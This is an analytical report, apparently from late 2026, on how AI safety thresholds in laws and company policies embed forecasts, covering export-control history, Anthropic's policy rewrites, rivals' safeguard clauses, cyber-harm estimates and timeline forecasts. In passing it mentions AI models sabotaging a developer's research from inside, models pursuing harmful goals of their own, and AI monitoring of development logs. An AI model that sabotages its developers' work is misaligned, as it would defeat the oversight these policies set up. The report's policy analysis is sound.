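The level stayed the same for 45 months and then rose five times in the next 30 months. The long gap was partly political. After Silicon Graphics, an American manufacturer, sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Congress passed a law in 1997 that required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to third-tier countries. The president could raise this notification level only after giving Congress 180 days to consider the change. In 1999 Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4 as the first personal computer that the US government had classified as a weapon.

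The government responded by reviewing the levels more often, and in July 1999 President Clinton promised a review every six months. Congress later cut its waiting period to 60 days. But changing the levels could not fix the measure itself, because by 2000 a buyer could link many permitted computers into a cluster that did the work of a forbidden one. That year the US General Accounting Office, which audited the executive branch for Congress, concluded that MTOPS was no longer a valid way to control computing power. The government replaced it in April 2006 with a measure called adjusted peak performance. This counts floating-point operations and gives specialised vector processors three times as much weight as ordinary ones, so it better distinguishes purpose-built supercomputers from clusters of common machines.

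### How far the parallel goes

The export thresholds rose 27-fold between October 1995 and January 2002, or about 1.7-fold a year on average. Training computation for leading models has been growing fivefold a year. If the thresholds roughly followed the market over the whole period, computer performance grew as much in the 45 months when the government left them unchanged as AI training computation now grows in about 15 months. An EU threshold that stays fixed from 2024 to the end of 2026 will therefore have fallen further behind than the export threshold had by July 1999.

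The history also suggests that a threshold and the measure it uses go out of date separately. Once officials wanted to change the threshold, they could do so in months, but they took years to replace the measure. Article 51(3) partly protects against this by letting the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators as well as change the threshold. California's review covers whole definitions, so it could do the same. Regulators may need these broader powers soon, because models can now gain capability from computation used after training.

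The government raised the levels largely because it could no longer keep powerful computers from the buyers it worried about. The increases therefore don't show that these computers had become harmless, and designing a weapon took as much computation in 2002 as in 1995. In 1998 the General Accounting Office criticised the government for setting the 1995 levels without analysing how those buyers might use the computers. A regulator who raised an AI threshold by analogy could wrongly treat a model as safe because it is common.

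An AI threshold also serves a different purpose from an export threshold. Refusing an export licence achieves almost nothing once a foreign buyer can get an equivalent computer elsewhere. But a government can still require a developer to test a model and report accidents when fifty other companies have similar models, and it may have more reason to. AI thresholds are more like export thresholds when anyone can download a model's weights, because no later rule can recall the copies.

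Manufacturers who were losing sales applied most of the pressure that raised the export levels. Developers just above an AI threshold have a similar reason to ask for a higher one. If better algorithms make smaller models dangerous and the threshold ought to fall, lowering it would benefit members of the public who don't know they are at risk. A review clause gives officials a regular occasion to consider a lower threshold, but someone still has to argue for it.

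## What company policies assume about safeguards, rivals and governments

When a company decides its model has crossed a threshold, it needs safeguards that work. It also needs its rivals to have similar safeguards, because otherwise people can do the same harm with a different model. It may need a government's help with the most demanding safeguards. Safety frameworks therefore contain forecasts about engineers, competitors and officials as well as AI. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it also reviewed how its expectations on these points had turned out.

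### The theory of change and its results

Anthropic listed four ways it had hoped the 2023 policy would reduce risk, and called them its theory of change. The middle column of the table gives the main forecast behind each, inferred from Anthropic's description.

| What Anthropic hoped for | What had to be true | Its verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure inside the company: staff would treat safeguards as a requirement for training and launching models | Engineers could build the safeguards in time | Succeeded for ASL-3 |
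| A "race to the top": other companies would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or shape laws | Rivals would gain something by matching Anthropic | Succeeded: OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the EU began to require them |
| Consensus about risks: crossing a threshold would produce evidence that persuaded others to act | Tests would give clear results | Mostly failed |
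| Help with the hardest safeguards: governments would coordinate once models became dangerous enough | Governments would see the danger and respond | Government action had been slow, with little progress at the US federal level |

All four are necessary forecasts, and the two disappointments were connected. Anthropic's tests left it unsure whether its models had become dangerous. That uncertainty gave governments less reason to act, and Anthropic saw no way to provide the strongest safeguards without their help. But it also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth, so clearer tests might not have been enough to make governments act.

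The best evidence of success concerns the safeguards. To meet the ASL-3 rules on misuse, Anthropic built classifiers, AI models that screen requests and answers. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite, believes the company would not have achieved this protection without something like the policy, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. He is less sure that the work deserved all the effort it got.

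The evidence about rivals is weaker. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed five months later, but a company can publish a framework without matching anyone's safeguards. As for safeguards, Anthropic says only that "some companies" have introduced similar classifiers.

### A security standard narrowed before use

ASL-3 also included a security standard meant to prevent the theft of model weights. Anthropic narrowed this standard on 14 May 2025. Eight days later, the company announced that it had applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

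The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders, which it defined as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. The standard still covered employees without such access and most outside attackers.

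Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" and argued in its changelog that the dangers behind ASL-3 did not call for protection against these insiders. It said the biological threat came from many people using an unguarded model, which they were more likely to get by bypassing its safeguards than by stealing its weights. In its view, the few employees able to steal the weights added little risk. For automated AI research, the company was worried about models sabotaging its work from inside, which does not require theft.

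This reasoning has gaps. A thief could publish the weights, which would give everyone a model without safeguards. A stolen model that could do a researcher's work would also speed up the thief's work, even if the model never sabotaged anything. Critics added that outside hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account, so excluding employees with access weakens protection against those hackers, whom the standard still covers. Anthropic has not said how many employees the exclusion applies to.

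Critics also suspected that Anthropic changed the standard because it could not meet the old one. The public record doesn't show whether they were right. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that "insiders" means Anthropic's own staff, and that the exclusion therefore does not cover employees of Amazon or Google, whose clouds run Anthropic's models.

Anthropic's conclusion that ASL-3 was feasible therefore applies to the narrower standard. Karnofsky wrote that some people had thought the company was aiming to stop even technical employees with authorised access, a goal he considered unrealistic in the time available. The forecast that engineers could build the safeguards in time may have come true partly because Anthropic reduced what they had to build.

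### Protecting models from states

Anthropic's 2025 policy required that any model able to dramatically accelerate AI progress have at least enough security to stop a state from stealing it. Anthropic also made an explicit forecast, writing that it believed the policy's safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later, it wrote that the strongest safeguards might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action".

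Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which grades the security of model weights from SL1 to SL5. SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the institutions most capable of cyberattacks. According to Anthropic, the report calls SL5 "currently not possible" and says that reaching it will probably require help from the national security community.

This doesn't show that the old requirement was impossible to meet. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, equates the minimum in Anthropic's earlier policy with SL4, one level lower. Anthropic had said only that it might need more than the minimum. Its current industry-wide recommendation for models that greatly accelerate research is also security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

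Karnofsky's argument about time is stronger. In February 2026 he wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights against state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much. In terms of the lead-time condition, the safeguards would take longer to build than the danger would take to arrive, so a company could keep its promise only by stopping development.

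### What version 3 changed

In 2025 Anthropic still described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". If it could not secure a model that needed ASL-3, even with temporary measures, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security was ready.

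Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could greatly accelerate research, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that the model wouldn't make even people backed by leading states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they used it or stole it. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

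Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. The Roadmap relies on a forecast that staff will work as hard to avoid public embarrassment as they would to avoid a pause. Karnofsky is fairly optimistic about this, because he thinks people respond better to a difficult goal they can reach than to one they can't.

There is some early evidence for his view. In February Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to report them through its bug bounty programme. It had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, using an automated system. Anthropic also met its goal of launching the ambitious security projects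 in less than two months, but starting a research project is much easier than making a model hard to steal.

### What companies do when rivals do less

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive explains how recruiting might lead rivals to copy the company's safeguards (Amodei, 2026). He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

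This could work well for practices that recruits notice and that cost little, but it is less likely to work for a safeguard that delays a profitable model by a year. Amodei also concedes that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence but speeds everyone up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, and thinks the company's safety standards are still far too low to make this worthwhile.

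All three leading companies have prepared for the possibility that rivals won't follow.

| Policy | Condition | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe | May loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, while making the case to the US government for regulation |
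| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | May not adopt some of its own |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must keep them stronger than the rival's |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals have strong safeguards | Must delay its own models if necessary to contain the risk or match those rivals |

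OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must confirm what its rival has done, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's is more open-ended and describes some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little for society unless every relevant developer adopts them. Anthropic took a similar position a year later.

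Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals did less, but now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. The old policy assumed that rivals would match Anthropic's safeguards, since otherwise Anthropic would weaken its own. The new one assumes that Anthropic will be able to tell what its rivals are doing, since it requires "clear evidence" of a lead or "strong evidence" of their safeguards.

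Neither condition for a delay applies in a close race with one careless competitor. Suppose Anthropic has five relevant rivals, each with an independent 80 percent chance of making a strong case for safety (these numbers are invented). All five would do so only about a third of the time. If a rival had a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match it, but did not promise to delay a model while it did so.

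### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic says its old promises depended on clearer evidence and more help from governments, which it had expected but did not get. Without them, it argues, a company that paused alone might let less careful ones take the lead. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

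Karnofsky goes further and says that promising to pause unilaterally was never a good idea, and that a voluntary pause was not a core goal of the project in 2023. He says the promise had also begun to distort Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have forced a very costly pause, so the company was under enormous pressure to conclude that no model had. He doesn't think it made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He also feared that abandoning the promise at the last moment would encourage other companies to drop theirs as soon as they became inconvenient.

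Critics reply that Anthropic dropped a binding promise just as it began to constrain the company. The commitment to pause was the main reason many of them valued the policy, and some say Anthropic employees repeatedly assured them that the company had bound itself. Others say people made career decisions on that understanding. If a company can revise a promise whenever keeping it becomes difficult, the promise gives outsiders little protection. Critics also reject the idea that politics was beyond Anthropic's control, because its leaders could have argued publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what.

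The timing gives the critics a good argument. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had reduced the risk from models pursuing harmful goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed both the threshold and the requirement. In November, Anthropic said it had met the remaining, higher threshold, on the basis of models it expected to build. The threshold's definition had changed by then, but a similar finding under the 2025 policy would have required Anthropic to have security against states in place before it trained or deployed those models.

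But the timing fits Anthropic's account too, because a company is most likely to re-examine a promise when keeping it becomes burdensome. A better test is whether Anthropic had made the conditions clear beforehand. Its policy had included an exception since 2023, and Anthropic broadened it in 2024, well before the rewrite. But the exception was in a footnote, and the opening of the 2025 policy described "a public commitment" without mentioning it. So although the promise was always conditional, readers had good reason to think it was firmer.

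Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion. They were rather negative about the rewrite at first, partly because dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some models Anthropic uses only internally, and noted that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguards already in place.

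They still think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it deploys the most capable models. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They argue that if the main problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

### Waiting for governments

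Anthropic has since asked for more regulation. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding rules that would let officials block or reverse the release of unsafe models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He complained that legislation "moves very slowly" compared with AI. In November he proposed a law with five elements, including outside evaluators working inside companies and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

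Governments have been more willing to require practices that companies have already adopted than to demand new ones. California, New York and the EU adopted rules on safety frameworks after the leading developers had published their own, and Karnofsky expects rules that follow existing practice to remain the easiest to pass. But security against state attackers requires some safeguards that depend on both companies and governments. These will not be introduced if companies promise only what they can achieve alone and legislators require only what companies already do. Anthropic's industry recommendations are meant to fill this gap, but they will have little effect unless legislators are willing to go beyond current practice.

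Companies also disagree about who should control the pace of AI development. In June OpenAI said that democratic governments should set the rules, and a day later Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic did not propose to stop alone. According to Quartz (2026), it argued that doing so would only change who led the field, and that a credible slowdown would require several leading laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. It added that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

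By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed within hours. The White House accord followed the same month. Amodei says it backed having evaluators inside companies, which Anthropic had just promised to accept. This is some evidence that one company's example can influence policy, although the accord is voluntary.

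Anthropic then slowed down, though no promise required it to. As well as pausing releases, it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Amodei considered six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 30 percent in six weeks.

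The delay counts against the view that Anthropic abandoned its promise simply to avoid slowing down. But only Anthropic decides when this delay ends, whereas a security pause under the 2025 policy would have lasted until the company met a published standard. The delay will also test Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, because its rivals can slow down too or use the time to overtake it.

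## Comparing the forecasts in different rules

The EU's threshold is a number of arithmetic operations, Anthropic's lower biological threshold is a degree of help to an amateur, and OpenAI's threshold for automated research is a speed. Determining which is strictest requires converting them to a common unit.

Thresholds for the same danger can differ too. OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm would follow. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore meet the first threshold but not the second. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Meta asks how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" an attack. The answer to Meta's question changes as attackers' other tools improve, whereas OpenAI measures biological help against a fixed baseline, the tools available in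 2021.

Test results also depend on how much computation testers let a model use. In the simulated network attack, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. If a threshold doesn't specify a token limit, two companies can test the same model and reach opposite conclusions about whether it crosses the threshold.

An analyst can still ask when a model will meet each rule's condition, how fast AI can progress before the rule fails, how many models the rule covers, and how much harm a model at the threshold would do, but each answer leaves out something important.

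### Crossing dates

Estimating when a quantity will cross a threshold requires a reference forecast. If the quantity is M today and grows by a factor of G each year, it will reach a threshold of X in ln(X/M) / ln G years.

Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint for autonomous work covered software tasks of up to eight hours. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour, so it had to double three times to reach eight hours. It would have done so in December 2026 if it doubled every seven months, or around February 2026 if it doubled every 3.6 months. The date for the same rule therefore shifts by ten months depending on the reference forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

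Model releases also don't follow trends smoothly. If training computation had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4, it would have passed 10^26 operations in about March 2024. The first model known to pass that threshold came out 11 months later and used more than four times as many operations.

Two rules can have the same crossing date even if, once the threshold is crossed, one requires a letter to the Commission and the other requires a company to stop training.

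### The fastest progress a rule tolerates

The lead-time condition gives a second scale for comparing the forecasts. Anthropic took at least seven months to build its ASL-3 protections. Suppose a developer with a sixfold buffer also needed seven months, and started only after a failed test. Its protections would be ready in time if effective compute grew by no more than 8.6-fold a year with tests every three months, or 5.2-fold with tests every six months.

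For a compute threshold, the relevant growth rate is that of algorithmic efficiency. If a dangerous model now needs ten times the threshold compute, and changing the threshold takes two years, the threshold will still cover dangerous models until it can be changed as long as efficiency grows by no more than 10^(1/2), or about 3.2-fold, a year.

In Anthropic's example of ninefold growth in effective compute, efficiency grows threefold a year. At that rate, the law would barely hold, but either of the developer's testing intervals would be too long. If efficiency grew ninefold a year, both rules would fail.

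Comparing rules on this scale assumes that each one targets the right danger. A company that tested every week for the wrong ability could tolerate extremely fast progress without preventing any harm. The scale also doesn't suit acceleration thresholds, which are triggered by the speed of progress itself. Those are better compared in months of extra progress, and by that measure Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds can be equivalent.

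### The number of models covered

Counting the models above a rule's threshold measures the regulator's workload. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models above the EU's threshold and 24 above California's. The count includes abandoned models, and it counts a downloadable model once, however many modified copies exist. It is also a poor way to compare company policies, because each policy covers only that company's models. A low count can mean either that a rule is well aimed or that it misses dozens of dangerous models.

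### Expected harm from cyberattacks

The fourth scale comes closest to what the rules are for. Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm for each kind of cyberattack as:

harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and suppose that AI adds 10 percent, or 5,000. They assume that 60 percent of these extra attempts succeed, because Claude Mythos Preview completed six of ten simulated attacks, and that each success causes $4 million in harm. That gives 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Nine other kinds of attack, from phishing to national-scale sabotage, bring the total to $67.9 billion.

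That total is for a model anyone can use. For other forms of access, they multiply the harm from each kind of attack by the estimated share of the model's help that would still reach those attackers.

| Access to a model like Mythos Preview | Central estimate of added harm per year | Range if the baseline is $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
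| Public access | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Trusted users only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these figures with $1 billion, the damage at which California and New York law treat an AI incident as catastrophic. The comparison is rough because the legal threshold applies to a single incident, while the estimates total the damage from a year of mostly small ones. On the central estimate, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access to bring annual harm below $1 billion.

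Almost all the inputs are the authors' own starting assumptions, chosen for illustration. The baseline of $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage comes from an outside estimate, but they chose the split among the ten kinds of attack so that the parts would add up to it. The multipliers for access have no source. They estimated one important probability at 60 percent from the simulated attack and at 8.4 percent by multiplying estimates for each stage, and they don't resolve the difference. The $0.32 billion figure therefore shows what a trusted-access programme would have to achieve, but it isn't evidence that any existing programme does.

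The calculation omits any benefit AI gives existing attackers, which lowers the estimate. If AI raised their success rate against large companies from 50 to 60 percent, that alone would add $20 billion. The calculation also omits any benefit to defenders, which raises the estimate, since they can use the same models to find and repair flaws.

A bigger problem is that the scale hardly distinguishes between models. The same method estimates harm of $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5, which completed the simulated attack twice in ten attempts, and $49.9 billion for a model that never completes it. Anterola and colleagues propose any full completion as the minimum trigger for safeguards, yet by their own estimate a model below that trigger causes about 50 times the reference harm. Most of the total comes from phishing and other common crimes that don't require the ability to complete the attack. They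 say that their trigger doesn't depend on the dollar figures, which is fair, but it means a regulator can't yet use the harm scale to decide where to put the trigger.

An average also doesn't show whether the harm comes from rare catastrophes or many small losses. In April 2026 Sentinel, a forecasting group, published an estimate that implies a 5 percent chance of a cyberattack or campaign causing more than $78 billion in damage by April 2027, with or without AI. That chance adds at least $3.9 billion to expected harm. Millions of small frauds could add the same amount, but a law against catastrophic risk is meant for the rare, large event. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to produce a figure.

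### Six rules in December 2026

The table gives one important forecast for each of six rules and labels it as stated, inferred or necessary. None of the six is labelled "inferred".

| Rule and condition | Embedded forecast | Label | How it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: more than 10^25 operations | Models that need the extra duties take more computation than this | Necessary | Weakened: DeepSeek V3 rivalled GPT-4o with a third of the threshold |
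| California's SB 53, heaviest duties: more than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The most dangerous models come from rich companies' largest training runs | Necessary | In doubt: GPT-5 may have used fewer operations |
| Anthropic, lower biological threshold: significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | Tests will show clearly whether a model gives this help | Necessary | Failed: Anthropic has relied on precaution since May 2025 |
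| Anthropic, October 2024: tests at least every six months | Abilities improve fairly smoothly with scale | Stated | In doubt: successes in the simulated attack rose from none in ten to six in ten within about two months |
| OpenAI, "High" for cyber: automates whole attacks on reasonably defended targets | Tests will show this by the time of release | Necessary | Held for GPT-5.5 |
| Anthropic, acceleration: progress at twice the baseline, observed or expected | AI will help to double the rate of progress | Stated | Open: Anthropic expects it but has not reported observing it |

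These results shouldn't be added up into a score. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so a dangerous model that it misses avoids less oversight than it would under a law that required approval. Counting failures by company would also be unfair, because both stated forecasts come from Anthropic, and a company that explains its reasoning gives critics more to check.

### What structural comparisons miss

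Existing comparisons mostly record which elements a policy contains. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that nine of twelve policies specify when or how often to run tests. Anthropic's policy would be one of the nine whether it required tests every three months or every six, even though the longer interval lowered the tolerable growth in the example above from 8.6-fold to 5.2-fold.

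The same comparison lists cyber operations among the dangers that Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 policies both cover, although only OpenAI had set a threshold for them. Four months later, the two policies treated similar models differently, which a reader could not have predicted from the list.

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would score 54 percent. The scores measure whether commitments are present, not how good they are, so a policy could score well for specifying a precise threshold in advance even if models would become dangerous long before reaching it.

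Structural comparison is still better for some questions, such as who can overrule a chief executive, which none of the four scales shows. That matters because even a well-chosen threshold is of little use if nobody inside the company has the authority to enforce it. Stelling and colleagues found that the median company scored zero for having a dedicated executive risk officer, and that seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

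### Forecasts that outsiders publish

Some organisations publish forecasts directly instead of leaving them implicit in a rule. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, sharply shortened its timelines on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) focus on a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them think it will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

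Lifland and colleagues' main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI has sped up progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given less than a 4 percent chance of so much acceleration by November. Their methods now give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest comes from a version of their main model adjusted to fit METR's estimate, and the latest from extrapolating how much staff at AI companies say the tools help them. These methods share much of their evidence, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than it seems. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors.

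AI Futures Project has often revised its forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence. Sentinel also moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). An analyst who used such forecasts to assign a date to a rule in the summer would need to revise that date by the end of the year.

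In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine how quickly AI has effects. The AI Futures Project's forecasts mainly concern what a model can do, which affects the probability of success in the harm formula, while slow adoption would mainly limit the number of attempts. Both sides could therefore agree on when a model will cross a capability threshold and still disagree about how long governments then have to respond.

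The record so far partly supports each side. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. AI experts had underestimated progress, and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, had underestimated it by more. Most forecasters on one panel expected the time horizon at 80 percent success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but AI solved one less than two years after the survey. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

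Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), has been wrong in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75 percent. Yet by November, the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. An analyst who used the scenario as a reference forecast would have dated a capability threshold too early and an acceleration threshold too late.

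Forecasts of government action are rarer. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts and superforecasters gave a 50 percent chance that by 2030 a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. If they and the AI Futures Project are both right, the first such restriction may well come after AI can replace the best human researchers.

### What leaders say and what their policies assume

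Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that by early 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do, would arrive within five years. A company's policy should at least work if its leader's prediction is right.

The forecast implicit in Anthropic's policy was hard to reconcile with its chief executive's. In January 2025 Dario Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*). Such systems would presumably be able to accelerate AI research. Anthropic's 2025 policy required models that dramatically accelerated it to be secured against states, and Karnofsky later saw no plausible way to achieve that security within two years without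 pausing or greatly slowing development. So Anthropic could meet the requirement only if AI progressed more slowly than Amodei expected, security improved much faster than Karnofsky thought plausible, or the company was willing to stop, possibly for years. The 2026 rewrite of the policy removed this conflict by dropping the requirement.

The gap was wider at xAI. Its founder, Elon Musk, predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. But *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published in December 2025, doesn't list xAI among the eight companies whose policies set conditions for halting development. It also doesn't list automated AI research among the dangers xAI's framework covers. If Musk had been right, xAI would have had such a system with no published condition for halting its development.

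Anterola and colleagues found in July 2026 that OpenAI's published evaluations did not yet include a usable test for its highest biological threshold. That threshold includes models that can make a biological agent from start to finish without human help. A superintelligent system might well be able to do this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word".

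These mismatches don't show who was insincere. A leader may exaggerate to attract investors or recruits, and a policy may lag behind its authors' beliefs because many people must approve it. Todd found that company leaders' recent forecasts had been only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. So safety teams would be unwise to treat their leaders' dates as mere publicity.

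### Asking companies for dates

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, explicitly requires a forecast. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. The Code also requires the tiers to be measurable, to be defined in terms of capabilities, and to include at least one that the model has not reached, so signatories always have another tier to forecast.

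Signatories give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so officials can receive estimates, which the public never sees, of when companies expect to reach their thresholds. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks but doesn't require them to include such estimates.

Companies define their own tiers, which makes their forecast dates hard to compare. If one company expects to exceed its next tier in one year and another in three, the first may expect faster progress or may just have a lower tier. Pistillo's proposal for more detailed frameworks would help, because a standard list of precursor capabilities would let companies forecast dates for the same milestones. Pistillo also wants frameworks to incorporate safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. A company could state in its safety case the pace of progress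 it assumes, and a reviewer could then compare that pace with the company's dates.

A company that wrote "between six months and ten years" would have given a range but told officials almost nothing. A probability for each of the next few years would be more useful, because the AI Office could later check whether events that a company called 30 percent likely happened about 30 percent of the time. This check would require many forecasts, so it would work better across all signatories than for one company.

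Companies may also slant their answers, giving officials a late date to avoid closer supervision or investors an early one to help raise money. The AI Office could ask for both dates and require the company to explain any difference.

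## Testing rules against unexpected futures, and revising them

Even careful forecasts can be wrong, so people who write safety rules also need to know how those rules would work in futures they don't expect. Planners in defence, climate policy and flood protection have faced the same problem, and some of their methods don't require anyone to say which future is most likely.

### Three planning methods

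Around 1990 the US Army was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead by extrapolating trends. Researchers at RAND thought trends were a poor guide in such uncertain times, and developed a method that starts from an existing plan instead of a forecast. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe five steps:

1. List the important assumptions behind the plan. An assumption is important if the organisation would significantly change its plan on learning that it was false.
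2. Look for plausible events that could make each assumption fail within the planning period.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or measurements that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less safe.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold (or to fail, if failure would be welcome).
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails.

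*Assumption-Based Planning* recommends finding good hedges by describing a plausible world in which an assumption has already failed. Dewar's later book of the same name concentrates on assumptions that are both "load-bearing" and vulnerable.

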